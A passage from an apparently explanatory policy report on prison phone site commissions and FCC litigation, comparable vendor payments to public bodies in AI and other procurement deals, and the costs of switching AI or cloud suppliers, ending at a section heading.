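Seventeen states, four sheriffs and the Louisiana Sheriffs' Association challenged the 2024 order. The case went to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

The attorneys general of the challenging states (State AGs, 2025) argued that no law authorised the FCC to ban commissions. The FCC relied on two sections of the Communications Act. Section 276 requires just and reasonable rates and charges for prison calls, but the states argued that it does not cover a company's "practices", such as paying a commission. Section 201 does regulate practices, but the states argued that it did not authorise this ban either.

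The states' argument about section 276 has some force because Congress knew about commissions when it passed the Act and did not mention them. But the 2017 ruling had shown how closely commissions and prices are connected. A regulator required to keep prices reasonable and let companies recover the costs prisons impose on them cannot easily do both while prisons can demand any payment they like.

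The prisoners' advocacy group Direct Action for Rights and Equality also objected to the order, arguing that the FCC had unlawfully included certain security costs in the 2024 caps, which would make the caps too high (DARE, 2025).

The case continued through several changes in FCC policy. In November 2024 the court refused to suspend the caps for two phone companies, Securus and Pay Tel, according to Prison Phone Justice's *First Circuit Rejects Request by Securus and Pay Tel to Stay FCC*. After the June 2025 postponement, the court also refused the FCC's request to put the case on hold, according to Communications Daily's *1st Circuit Denies FCC Request to Delay Consideration of Prison Calling Challenges* (2025).

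At oral argument in October 2025, Louisiana's lawyer, Kelsey Smith, told the judges that the FCC had failed to analyse security measures reasonably, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urges Court to Pause Prison Phone Case as Agency Changes Rules* reports. The FCC then included the disputed security costs in its new caps, and the states agreed that this part of their case no longer mattered. The phone companies' challenges were also no longer at issue, but the states' challenge to the commission ban remained because the FCC had kept the ban.

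In early October 2026, the First Circuit upheld most of the 2024 order, including the FCC's power to prohibit site commissions, according to UCC Media Justice, a church-affiliated advocacy group that supported the order in the case. The court also rejected advocates' requests for a clearer consumer disclosure and for stricter conditions on alternative pricing plans, such as a flat monthly fee. These plans can cost some callers more per minute than the caps allow. For example, a $20 plan with 300 minutes costs under 7 cents a minute for someone who uses all of them, but 20 cents a minute for someone who uses only 100.

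The ruling leaves open whether the current prices are lawful. Four advocacy organisations and NCIC, a phone company that had asked the FCC to reconsider the commission ban, have challenged the 2025 order. A lottery sent their cases to the D.C. Circuit, which agreed in April 2026 to transfer them to the First Circuit (Dreid, 2026, *Advocates Get FCC Prison Call Rate Cases Moved To 1st Circ*). UCC Media Justice and its allies filed their brief in September 2026, and the group expects oral argument in 2027. The First Circuit will then consider how the FCC calculates its caps and how much security spending callers should fund. The FCC is separately considering permanent caps and additives.

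Even if the advocates win, they could lose some of the protection they want against payments. If the court rejected only the higher caps, the FCC would have to set new ones and decide again how to reimburse jails.

### Did the rules end phone service in Baxter County?

Opponents of the 2024 order said it could cause prisoners to lose phone service altogether. Their main example was the jail in Baxter County, Arkansas, where the sheriff shut off prisoners' phone calls in 2025. Quandt investigated the case.

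The rules could have that effect in two ways. The cap could be so low that no company is willing to serve the jail, or a company could be willing to provide calls but the jail might refuse to supervise them without being paid. Baxter County looks more like the second case, since the sheriff ended the service. The 2024 order did not require jails to stop offering calls, and it allowed companies to reimburse jails for their costs. The county could also have paid for supervision from its own budget.

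One jail out of roughly 3,000 U.S. jails is weak evidence that the caps made phone service unworkable. The concern that companies might leave still has some basis. The FCC concluded in 2025 that companies might have received too little under its earlier method. The state auction study's simulations suggested that far fewer companies might bid if a cap of 90 cents a call came with a ban on fees, the combination the 2024 order imposed on prisons. Small jails, which the study did not cover, have higher costs per minute.

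At the usage estimated above, the 2-cent additive would give a jail holding 40 people about $200 a month, far less than the wages of an officer to supervise calls. The FCC gave very small jails a higher cap for the phone company's costs but the same 2 cents for the jails' own costs. A higher additive would make prisoners' families pay more for each call, so a jail with large fixed costs has a better case for a separate public grant.

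The FCC cannot solve this problem alone, because it regulates phone companies and not jails. A state can stop a company from paying a sheriff and can also make the sheriff provide phones, while the FCC can do only the first.

### New York's lowest-price rule

New York acted long before the FCC. Its prisons used to take 57.5% of call revenue, and a 15-minute call cost about $5.40. When the state stopped taking the commission in 2007, the price fell to $2.30, a drop almost exactly equal to the commission.

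New York's legislature then wrote the change into law. When the prison department compares bids for phone service, it must emphasise the lowest possible cost to the people using the phones. It may not accept revenue beyond its reasonable cost of setting up and running the service.

In 2010 the price fell again, to 72 cents. The end of the commission explains the first reduction but not this one, because the state had already stopped taking a commission. The instruction to favour low prices probably explains much of the second reduction, although phone technology was also getting cheaper. Calls per prisoner rose by about 80% after the 2010 reduction.

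New York's 2010 price of 4.8 cents a minute was lower than the FCC's 2024 cap for prisons and less than half of the 2025 cap. A large state prison system is cheaper to serve than a county jail, so the same rule would not produce the same price everywhere. But New York's price is good evidence that a buyer that wants low prices can get them without a tight federal cap. The law did not cover New York's county jails, which could still take commissions.

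Lawsuits had been less effective. Families who had paid for calls sued New York, arguing that the commission was an unlawful tax, but the state's highest court rejected their claim in 2009.

### Free calls

Several states have gone further and pay for the calls themselves. Connecticut was the first, in 2022. New York followed in August 2025, when it made calls from its state prisons free.

| State | Free since | Where | Earlier price of a 15-minute call |
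|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | July 2022 | State prisons and jails | Up to about $4.87 |
| California | January 2023 | State prisons | About $0.38 |
| Massachusetts | December 2023 | State prisons and county jails | About $1.80 in state prisons |

Making prison calls free changes the buyer's incentives more than banning commissions does, because the state then pays for the service its prisons choose. A higher price costs the state money, and a payment from the phone company would work like a discount.

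Prisoners in all three states called more once calls were free, but the increase is hard to predict from earlier price cuts. The auction study's demand estimate implies that each prisoner would make about 24 calls a month if calls were free. New Jersey's prisoners were already making 27 a month at 66 cents a call, so the estimate is probably too low for some states. The savings also varied. Connecticut removed one of the highest prices in the country, while California had already negotiated its price down to 2.5 cents a minute. Even in California, free calls mean that families don't have to set up and fund a prepaid account.

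The main risk is that the state will limit calls to save money. In the worked auction, free calls would raise use to 200,000 minutes a month, and at 4 cents a minute the state would owe the phone company $8,000. It could halve that bill by halving the time prisoners may spend on the phone. Connecticut's law guards against this by guaranteeing each prisoner at least 90 minutes of calls a day. A state could also pay the company a fixed amount per prisoner, so that extra calls would not add to the state's bill. But the company would then have a reason to discourage calls.

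### Services outside the federal ban

The federal ban covers payments connected with phone and video calls. Companies also sell prisoners text messages, music, films, games and books, often on tablets they provide to the prison for free, and they handle money transfers from families.

The FCC cannot use the Martha Wright-Reed Act to cap the price of a message as it caps the price of a call. Communications law lists several kinds of "advanced communications services", including internet calling, electronic messaging and video conferencing. The Act extends the FCC's power over prison communications to most of these services, but not to electronic messaging. Entertainment and money transfers are not advanced communications services.

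Prisons often buy calls and tablets in a single contract, so a company can use a commission on tablet services to win the phone contract. Suppose two companies offer the same price for calls, and one expects to earn $5,000 a month from messages and films at the prison. It can offer the prison $3,000 of that money as a commission, then recover the payment by raising the price of messages, which no federal cap limits. If messages become expensive, some prisoners will switch to calls, but those who rely on tablets for films or books have no such alternative.

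A regulator could treat any payment under a combined contract as a payment for the phone service. This would be simple to enforce but would also catch genuine reimbursements for work on the tablet system. A state could instead require separate bids for calls and tablets, so that profits from one could not fund the other. Separate contracts might cost more to run, especially for a small jail managing two suppliers. The most direct solution is for the state to apply New York's rule to every service that prisoners pay for, comparing bids by users' total spending and limiting the prison's income to its costs.

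## Payments from AI vendors to public bodies: which deals resemble a commission

Site commissions led prisons and jails to prefer expensive calls because their phone contracts combined five conditions:

- The vendor pays the body that chooses it.
- That body keeps the money.
- Other people pay for the service.
- Those people cannot go elsewhere.
- The payment counts in the award.

A vendor's payment gives a public body a reason to want a higher price if the body's share of the vendor's revenue is larger than the share of the bill it pays from its own budget. For each dollar added to the bill, the body gains the first share minus the second. A prison that collected the average 67% commission and paid for no calls gained 67 cents. An office that pays its own AI bill and gets 10% back loses 90 cents, so it still wants a lower price.

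The payment also does less harm when users can leave, because they will do so if the price rises, which leaves less money to share. Requiring every vendor to pay the same amount reduces the harm too, since the payment then gives the buyer no reason to prefer one of them.

Purchasing bodies collect small fees on sales made through their contracts. Of the deals below, only these fees give a public body a share of what general AI vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google earn. Agencies usually pay for those companies' products themselves, so a revenue share paid to the buying agency would work like a discount, as the one-dollar offers of 2025 did. In the deals that more closely resemble a commission, prisoners, drivers and hospitals pay under contracts they did not choose.

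### AI monitoring of prison calls

Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, has been developing AI models since 2023, according to Futurism's *Collect Call*. It trained one model for use in Texas on seven years of calls from the state's prisons. Its president, Kevin Elder, says the system can monitor communications in real time and detect when people are contemplating crimes. Scripps News reported that by late 2025 the system had been in early use for about a year.

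Older products have narrower uses. Securus's Investigator Pro recognises speakers by their voices. The Intercept and The Appeal reported in 2019 that New York had enrolled about 92% of its roughly 50,000 state prisoners in a voice recognition system. Verus, made by LEO Technologies, transcribes calls using Amazon's speech recognition and searches the text for keywords. The jail in Suffolk County, New York, was an early user of Verus.

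Phone companies told the FCC that they spent $569.9 million on safety and security in 2022. Monitoring accounted for $99.9 million and voice biometrics for $44.6 million, together about a quarter of the total. Nobody can tell from these figures how much the companies spent on AI. Some companies included under monitoring basic functions such as blocking forbidden numbers, and some put all their costs into two of the FCC's seven categories.

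The FCC's 2025 decision to count all seven categories added $346 million to the costs it uses to set its price caps. As Prison Phone Justice pointed out, this lets companies such as Securus pass the cost of monitoring on to callers.

Phone companies used to give jails this technology as a kickback, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*. The FCC's 2024 order stopped companies from using call revenue to fund most of it, so jails had to pay for it themselves. Securus and a smaller company, Pay Tel, told the FCC that many jails then gave up the tools because they couldn't afford them.

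The FCC treated this as evidence that the caps were too low. But if a jail stops using a tool when it has to pay, its officials may not think the tool is worth the price. If callers pay instead, officials never have to decide whether it is. The Prison Policy Initiative also objects that neither the companies nor the FCC published data to support the industry's case.

The earlier auction example shows how monitoring could replace a cash commission. Under the 11-cent prison cap, a company that pays the prison only the 2-cent additive makes $7,250 a month in profit if the prison ignores price. If the prison awards points for monitoring, rival companies will offer more of it until they have spent that profit. Callers still pay $15,950 a month, and the prison receives up to $7,250 worth of surveillance technology instead of cash.

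AI monitoring can therefore meet all five conditions, although the vendor pays in kind. Software is less tempting than cash, since a sheriff cannot use it to buy patrol cars, and the monitoring may prevent some crimes. But the FCC's ban on giving jails free services may not stop this arrangement, because the FCC now counts monitoring as a cost of providing calls. A jail that bought monitoring separately, from its own budget, would have a reason to check whether it worked.

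### Payment per fine or per sum recovered

A city that pays its speed camera vendor a part of each fine is in much the same position as a jail that takes a commission. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the company that ran the cameras received $16.25 of each $40 ticket, and the county received $23.75. The county would have received the same amount if the company had collected the fines and paid it a commission of about 59%.

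The same company, by then part of Xerox, also ran Baltimore's cameras and was paid per ticket. City officials said fewer than 1 in 400 tickets were wrong. One camera recorded a stationary car as speeding. The consulting firm URS then audited a sample of tickets from 2012 and found 10.3% were wrong and another 26% were questionable. The city had already shut the cameras down when the Baltimore Sun published these results in 2014.

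The audit does not prove that payment per ticket caused the errors, because a faulty radar unit makes the same mistakes under any contract. But the contract gave Xerox less reason to look for them. Suppose a vendor receives a fee *F* for each ticket, pays a penalty *L* for each one that proves wrong, and believes that a particular ticket has a probability *q* of being right. It gains from issuing the ticket if

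*F* > *L* × (1 − *q*)

A party paid a fee per ticket gains from every ticket it issues if there is no penalty for wrong ones. If the penalty is ten times the fee, it gains only when it is more than 90% sure the ticket is right. If only half of the wrong tickets come to light, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect. Wrong tickets can go unnoticed because many people will pay a $40 fine without contesting it.

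Maryland prohibited payment per ticket when a contractor operated the cameras, but local governments argued that they were the operators and the contractor merely assisted them. The legislature closed this gap in 2014, though it let existing contracts run until 2017. A flat monthly fee removes the vendor's incentive to issue doubtful tickets, but the city still has one because it keeps the whole fine.

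Baltimore's cameras used radar and predate current AI, but a city could pay in the same way for an AI system that spots drivers holding phones. Unlike prisoners, drivers can usually avoid the charge by obeying the law, though that doesn't protect them from a wrong ticket.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays contractors to find claims it should not have paid. These recovery auditors search billing data with software and have staff review the medical records in harder cases. In the audit programme's early years, they kept 9% to 12.5% of most of the money they recovered. They look for billing errors of all kinds and refer suspected fraud to investigators.

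The Health Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the auditors had identified $1.3 billion in improper payments over two years. Hospitals and other providers appealed about 6% of the overpayment findings and won 44% of those appeals, so appeals overturned about 2.6% of all the findings. The true error rate could be higher, since an appeal can cost more than the claim is worth, but it is probably far below 44%, because providers tend to appeal the cases they expect to win.

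An auditor that loses an appeal has to return its fee. In the formula above, this cancels the fee on a wrong finding but adds no penalty, so a doubtful claim is still worth pursuing if the review costs little. Medicare later addressed this problem more directly by delaying the auditors' fees until a second stage of appeal and requiring auditors to keep overturned findings below a limit. The buyer's incentive is also weaker than Baltimore's, because the recovered money goes back to the funds that pay for patients' care, and the officials who choose the auditors cannot spend it on their own office.

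A vendor can also produce large numbers of false accusations without a contingency fee. Michigan bought its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, under an ordinary contract. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the system had found fraud without human involvement, and 93% of the findings were wrong. Penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit went into a special fund that the unemployment agency could use for its own costs. The agency gained from false accusations even though MiDAS's vendors did not, and a ban on contingency fees would not have changed that.

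### Fees that purchasing bodies collect

Many agencies buy AI through a contract that another public body has negotiated, and that body often charges a fee on each sale. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, collects 0.75% of sales made through its main catalogue of approved vendors. The buying agency pays this fee as part of the vendor's price, and the vendor passes it on to GSA. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to this catalogue in August 2025.

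NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative run by the states' chief procurement officers, collects 0.25% of vendors' sales under its contracts. One state leads the competition for a contract, and other states and their cities can then use it. A state that joins the contract may add its own fee, which gives it income when its cities buy.

These fees pay for real work, and they do not favour one vendor over another because every vendor on the same contract pays the same rate. They can still weaken the purchasing body's incentive to negotiate a low price. If GSA negotiated a further 10% off a $10 million AI purchase, the agencies buying the product would save $1 million and GSA would lose $7,500 in fees. That loss is small by comparison, and GSA's reputation depends partly on the discounts it obtains, so the fee alone is unlikely to deter GSA from seeking the discount.

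The greater risk is that the fee rises above the cost of the service. GAO found in 2002 that GSA's catalogue fee, then 1%, brought in far more than the programme cost to run, and GSA reduced it to 0.75% in 2004. Buyers put some downward pressure on such fees when they can use a different contract, and a city can often choose between several cooperatives. Federal agencies may have less choice in future, because a March 2025 executive order directed them to move purchasing of common goods and services to GSA.

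A cooperative also earns more when its contracts have more vendors and more sales, whether or not the products work well. The fee gives it no reason to pay for tests that might prevent sales, yet cities that adopt such a contract may assume that somebody has tested the AI products on it.

### Hospital trusts and Sensyne Health

Several English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, gave the AI company Sensyne Health access to patient data in return for shares in the company. Sensyne analysed anonymised records to help drug companies develop medicines. Trusts also received annual payments towards their IT and a royalty on revenue from this research. According to Digital Health, Sensyne had 16 agreements with NHS trusts and US health systems, and its database held 48.3 million patient records, 12.9 million of them from the UK.

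Sensyne was worth £225 million when it joined the London stock market in 2018 with several trust agreements in place, according to City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate*. Revenue grew more slowly than expected, and by early 2022 the company was warning that it would run out of money.

In April 2022 Sensyne agreed to a £15 million rescue that left its existing shareholders with almost nothing. Its shares fell by as much as 89% in a day and it left the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer's Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022). *Sensyne Health delisted* (2022), from the technology site Fudzilla, reported that shares held by Oxford's university and hospital trust lost $11.12 million in value, and those held by Chelsea and Westminster's trust lost $6.52 million. Most of these losses were on shares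 that trusts had received in exchange for data. HSJ's *Trusts left with valueless company shares given in exchange for patient data* reported that several trusts began reviewing their data agreements, but some of the projects continued.

The Sensyne deals only partly resemble a commission. The company paid the trusts that chose to work with it, and the trusts kept the payments. But patients did not pay, so the trusts had no reason to want a higher price for anything patients used. Patients contributed data, over which they had limited control because England's national opt-out from sharing health records does not generally cover anonymised data.

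Owning shares in a vendor can also distort a public body's later purchases. Suppose a hospital trust owns 2% of an AI company, and a contract with the trust would make the company worth £10 million more. Choosing that company would raise the value of the trust's shares by £200,000, so the trust would gain by choosing it over a rival whose product was worth £150,000 more to the hospital. The trust also has a reason to keep quiet about faults in the company's products, because bad publicity would lower the value of its shares.

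A trust can avoid both problems by taking a fixed payment for data access. It would give up any share in a successful company but keep the payment if the company failed. A trust that wants to share in the profits could hand its shares to a separate body with no role in choosing vendors.

### The US government's share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The payment was a condition for export licences, according to a Financial Times report described in the Dayton Daily News. Paoli (2025) reported that by the end of August no regulation had put the arrangement into law, and that Nvidia had recorded no sales of the chip concerned to China in its latest quarter.

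In December 2025, a new arrangement set a 25% rate for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that President Trump had asked for 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

The government collects the 25% as an import tariff. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but those bound for China must first enter the United States for testing by an independent laboratory, and the tariff falls due when they arrive. Chips for most domestic uses are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identifies three legal doubts about this design:

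- The law behind the tariff lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, but this tariff may exist only to charge for exports.
- Another law forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application.
- The Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The government can reply that the tariff falls on imports and that a chip made in the United States would avoid it. This defence is rather weak if the chips enter the country only because the government requires them to be tested there. But a court may never decide the question. The companies that pay the tariff are the obvious plaintiffs, and if they won, the government could refuse their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

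The arrangement remains in force and has probably raised little money. The United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, nearly 580,000 of them H200s (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). But in July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In its November forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

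This is a licensing decision, since the government is not buying the chips. It resembles a commission because a public body that can grant or refuse something valuable receives more money when it grants it. A bad decision would harm people who would be less safe if China's military gained computing power, and they have no part in the deal.

A government that owns shares in a supplier could have a conflict of interest when it buys from that supplier. Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. Federal agencies buy Nvidia's chips, directly or through cloud companies, so with a stake the government would profit from its own choice of supplier, like the hospital trust in the example above.

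### Why the Treasury rule protects federal agencies better than cities

A federal agency generally cannot keep a commission. Under 31 U.S.C. 3302, an official who receives money for the government must deposit all of it in the Treasury unless another law provides an exception. Congress then decides how to spend it. If an AI vendor paid a federal agency 10% of the fees it collected from the public, the agency's own budget would not increase.

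Agencies cannot easily avoid the deposit rule by having vendors pay someone else. The Defense Department once asked travel agencies bidding for its business to pay fees into recreation funds for military personnel. In *Scheduled Airlines Traffic Offices v. Department of Defense* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that this broke the rule because the fees on official travel belonged in the Treasury.

Congress has made exceptions for some of the bodies most likely to receive such payments. GSA's catalogue fees go into a fund that pays for its purchasing work, and the federal Bureau of Prisons keeps its income from prisoners' calls in a trust fund for prisoner services. The rule is also less useful against payments in kind, such as free software or training, because there is no money to deposit.

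The rule also doesn't stop the government as a whole from wanting the money. The chip tariff goes to the Treasury, so the licensing office gains nothing from approving a sale. But the president personally negotiated the rate, and a president can claim credit for revenue no matter which agency receives it.

No single rule covers states and cities. Some must pay their income into a general fund, while others let a department keep it in a special fund, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with its penalties. A general fund protects less in a small government. The federal official who chooses a vendor has almost no influence over how Congress spends a deposit. But in a small county, the board that approves the contract may also write the budget, and the sheriff who recommended the vendor can ask that board for the money a few weeks later.

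Local governments also charge residents directly for many services that nobody else can provide, such as building permits, parking and court records. Suppose a city that receives 20,000 permit applications a year wants an AI assistant to check them. One vendor would charge the city $3 per application, or $60,000 a year. Another would charge applicants $10 each, or $200,000 a year, and give the city $4 of each fee, or $80,000 a year. If the city scores bids by their effect on its own budget, the second offer ranks $140,000 ahead of the first, even though it is more expensive overall.

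This contract would meet all five conditions, and the AI model inside the product could come from any of the large vendors. The city could prevent the problem by counting what applicants pay as part of the price, as New York's law on prison phones counts what callers pay.

### The deals compared

AI call monitoring most closely resembles a site commission, followed by speed cameras paid per ticket. Purchasing fees look similar but have little effect on which vendor wins. The table applies the five conditions to each deal, with the site commission for comparison.

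| Deal | Vendor pays the body that chooses it | That body keeps the money | Others pay | They cannot go elsewhere | Payment counts in the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, callers | Yes | Often |
| AI call monitoring | In kind | Yes, it keeps the tools | Yes, callers | Yes | If the jail scores monitoring |
| Baltimore speed cameras | In effect, through a split of fines | Yes | Yes, drivers | Partly; most can avoid fines by obeying the limit | Through the vendor's fee |
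| Medicare recovery audits | In effect, through a split of recoveries | No, it returns to Medicare's funds | Yes, hospitals and other providers | Mostly | Through the vendor's fee |
| GSA catalogue fee | Pays GSA, which approves vendors; other agencies place most orders | Yes | Yes, ordering agencies | Partly | No, the rate is the same for all |
| NASPO ValuePoint fee | Pays the cooperative; states and cities place the orders | Yes | Yes, states and cities | No, they can use other contracts | No, the rate is the same for all |
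| Sensyne Health | Yes, in shares, payments and royalties | Yes | No, but patients' data pays for the deal | Mostly | Probably, as part of the offer |
| China chip share | Pays the government that grants the licence | The Treasury does | Nvidia or its Chinese customers | Partly | A condition of the licence |

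## Vendor lock-in: what makes it costly to leave an AI supplier

A public body that takes no money from its vendor may still keep a worse product because leaving costs too much. In the earlier example, a rival product would have been worth $200,000 a year more to the benefits office, or $600,000 over three years, but the office stayed with its vendor because switching would have cost $900,000. Some of that cost is technical, some is contractual, and some comes from how the agency and its staff work. Removing one part may not lower the total enough for the buyer to leave.

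### What an agency has to replace

The office's assistant uses policy manuals, scanned forms and past conversations. Copying these files is usually easy, but making them usable in another system can take more work. Many AI systems search documents by converting each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different models produce incompatible lists, so the new vendor has to process the whole collection again. The contract can add to the cost. According to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024), one federal agency had to pay to regain ownership of its data after a contractor moved it to a vendor's cloud.

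The office may also have trained the vendor's model further on its own past cases. If the vendor keeps the adapted model, the office has to repeat the training on another model, which it can do only if it saved the training examples.

Prompts are written instructions to a model. Staff refine them by trial and error, often to correct one model's particular mistakes. An agent workflow is a chain of actions that a model carries out, such as looking up a case, checking the applicant's income against a rule and drafting a letter. Each step needs the previous step's result in the expected form, so a replacement model that phrases or formats its results differently can break the chain.

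To find out whether a new model is good enough, the office needs a test set, meaning example cases with known correct answers. Many buyers don't have one. An existing set can also favor the old model if staff wrote the answers by editing that model's output.

The assistant is also linked to other software, such as the case-management and staff login systems, and developers have to rebuild these links for a new vendor. The agency's security officials then have to assess and authorise the new system before it can handle residents' records. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) points out that secrecy rules in defence make switching vendors harder by limiting which vendors and engineers can work on a system.

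The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. Bright and colleagues argue that users learn a model's quirks and come to trust it, and that this trust does not transfer easily to another model. This is plausible, but they infer it from general research on trust in AI and did not measure what happens when an agency switches.

Finally, the office may have to buy software licences again. The invented figures below show how these parts could add up to the $900,000.

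| Part of the switching cost | Kind | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data and its format | Technical and contractual | $150,000 |
| Adapted model | Technical and contractual | $50,000 |
| Prompts and agent workflows | Technical | $200,000 |
| Test sets, and running both systems side by side | Technical and organisational | $100,000 |
| Links to other software | Technical | $150,000 |
| Security authorisation | Organisational | $100,000 |
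| Staff habits and retraining | Organisational | $100,000 |
| Repurchased licences | Contractual | $50,000 |

Even if the contract let the office export its data for free, in a form the rival could use at once, moving would still cost $750,000. That is more than the $600,000 that the better rival is worth over three years.

### What breaks when one model replaces another

Buyers have to replace models even if they stay with the same vendor, because vendors retire old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a way to manage these replacements in commercial products, gives a replacement cycle of roughly 12 months. Each retirement affects every product built on the model. A buyer may also have to replace a model for political reasons, as US agencies did when the government ordered them to stop using Claude.

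Comparing models is difficult because a model's performance depends on its prompt. If the office tests a rival's model with prompts that its staff refined for the current one, the rival's model may look worse than it is. To compare models fairly, the office has to adapt the prompts for each one, so it does part of the switching work before it knows whether to switch.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well prompts carry over between models by trying prompts optimised for each of 11 models on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, the transferred prompts lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% compared with its ordinary prompt. A buyer that reuses its prompts with a new supplier may therefore lose little accuracy, but it loses the benefit of having refined them and has to do that work again.

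These were single questions, and small differences matter more in agent workflows. Suppose a workflow has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 67%. Real workflows can catch and repeat some failed steps, so the loss may be smaller.

Good tests shorten the work considerably. The software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It then adopted a set procedure, which cut the time to a couple of weeks:

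1. Run a set of test tasks on the new model to find the ones that fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks and test again until all of them pass.
3. Check that the product's existing workload still runs properly, and add new test tasks if it doesn't.

This is one company's account of its own method, and some of the time saved probably came from experience. But it suggests that much of the time spent on the first replacement was due to the lack of a procedure and tests, which a buyer can prepare in advance.

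Most buyers may not prepare for a model's retirement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that developers made about 80% of their moves off retired models only after the old model stopped working. The share was higher when the provider had given less notice. The failures were often quiet, so in a benefits office an applicant could miss out on food aid before anyone noticed a fault. Volunteers maintain many open-source applications, so an agency with a paid support contract should do better.

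When a vendor retires a model, the office also has a good opportunity to leave, because it has to redo some of the work anyway. In the table, the adapted model, the prompts and workflows, and the testing come to $350,000. If the office has to spend all of that to move to its current vendor's next model, leaving costs $550,000 more than staying. The rival is worth $600,000, so the office gains by leaving. If the next model is similar enough to halve the work, leaving costs $725,000 more than staying, and the office should stay.

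When a vendor retires a model, an agency can switch to a rival only if it can buy from one in time. VA leaders told GAO that awarding a contract can take two years. If it takes that long and models last about one year, starting a competition after learning of a retirement is too late. The agency needs to have access to several vendors' models already, such as through GSA's USAi platform.

### Why cloud customers rarely switch

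Many organisations run their software and reach AI models through a cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with the same provider after ten years.

The switching rate alone doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. The CMA also found that the two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), had for years earned returns well above what it cost them to raise capital. Competition would normally reduce such returns. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

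Part of the problem was egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. The CMA could not judge these fees by what customers paid, because customers who stay to avoid the fees don't pay them. It therefore used real customers' stored data to calculate, in *Appendix M*, what moving all of it once would cost at list prices. The average was between 0% and 10% of a year's cloud spending, depending on the provider. The smallest customers would generally have paid a larger share.

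Fees of this size cannot explain the low switching rate on their own. Even a fee of 10% of a year's spending would be worth paying to move to a rival that was 5% cheaper, because the customer would save 15% of a year's spending over a typical three-year contract. The fees matter more to customers with a lot of data, and to those who pay them repeatedly because they use two clouds at once. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* suggests that some customers did not name the fees as decisive because they also faced other obstacles, including differences between providers' features and interfaces, and staff skills that don't transfer.

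Microsoft and AWS have since agreed to remove the fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, even if the customer moves only one service, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). If the switching rate stays below 1%, that will be further evidence that the fees were not the main barrier. In October 2026 the CMA concluded that the two companies could do more. The following month, it asked developers how they use identity management, which controls who can access what, and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

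### Licences that cost more on a rival's cloud

A software vendor that also runs a cloud can make its software more expensive on other clouds. The CMA found in 2025 that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers. Customers who already had Microsoft licences usually could not use them on AWS or Google Cloud.

Suppose an agency pays Microsoft $600,000 a year for computing and $400,000 for software that runs on it. A rival offers the same computing for $500,000, but Microsoft's software costs $550,000 on the rival's cloud. If the agency switched, it would save $100,000 on computing but pay $150,000 more for software, so its total bill would rise by $50,000 a year.

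This extra charge recurs every year, while a switching cost is something the buyer pays once. The earlier test therefore needs another term. The buyer gains by moving only if

(*d* − *r*) × *T* > *S*

Here *d* is the rival's yearly advantage if the software cost the same on both clouds, *r* is the yearly licence penalty, *T* is the number of years and *S* is the switching cost. In the example, *d* is $100,000 and *r* is $150,000. The agency would stay even if moving were free, so better data formats or more portable prompts would not lead it to switch.

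US agencies report both kinds of cost. GAO randomly selected six federal agencies, and officials at five described restrictive software licences that had affected their cloud projects. Three agencies had to buy licences again to use software in the cloud, and one paid more to convert existing licences. Both costs add to *S*. Two agencies paid extra fees to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud, which adds to *r*. At three agencies, a vendor required or encouraged the use of its own cloud.

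Six agencies are too few to represent the whole government. GAO's earlier *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) found similar problems in all three Defense Department bodies it examined, though in only two of six individual projects. None of the six agencies in the later review had full guidance on identifying restrictive licences and limiting the damage, and GAO found that they did not consider the problem a priority.

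According to Bright and colleagues, who cite GAO, the US Department of Agriculture avoided even higher switching costs by paying $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's competing suite would have cost. If the two products were equally useful, the department must have expected switching to cost more than $112 million. If its staff worked better with Office, part of the extra money bought a better product. The case shows how much more a vendor can charge a customer who would find it expensive to leave, but it does not show that Microsoft raised its price at renewal.

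### Do language models lock buyers in less than older software?

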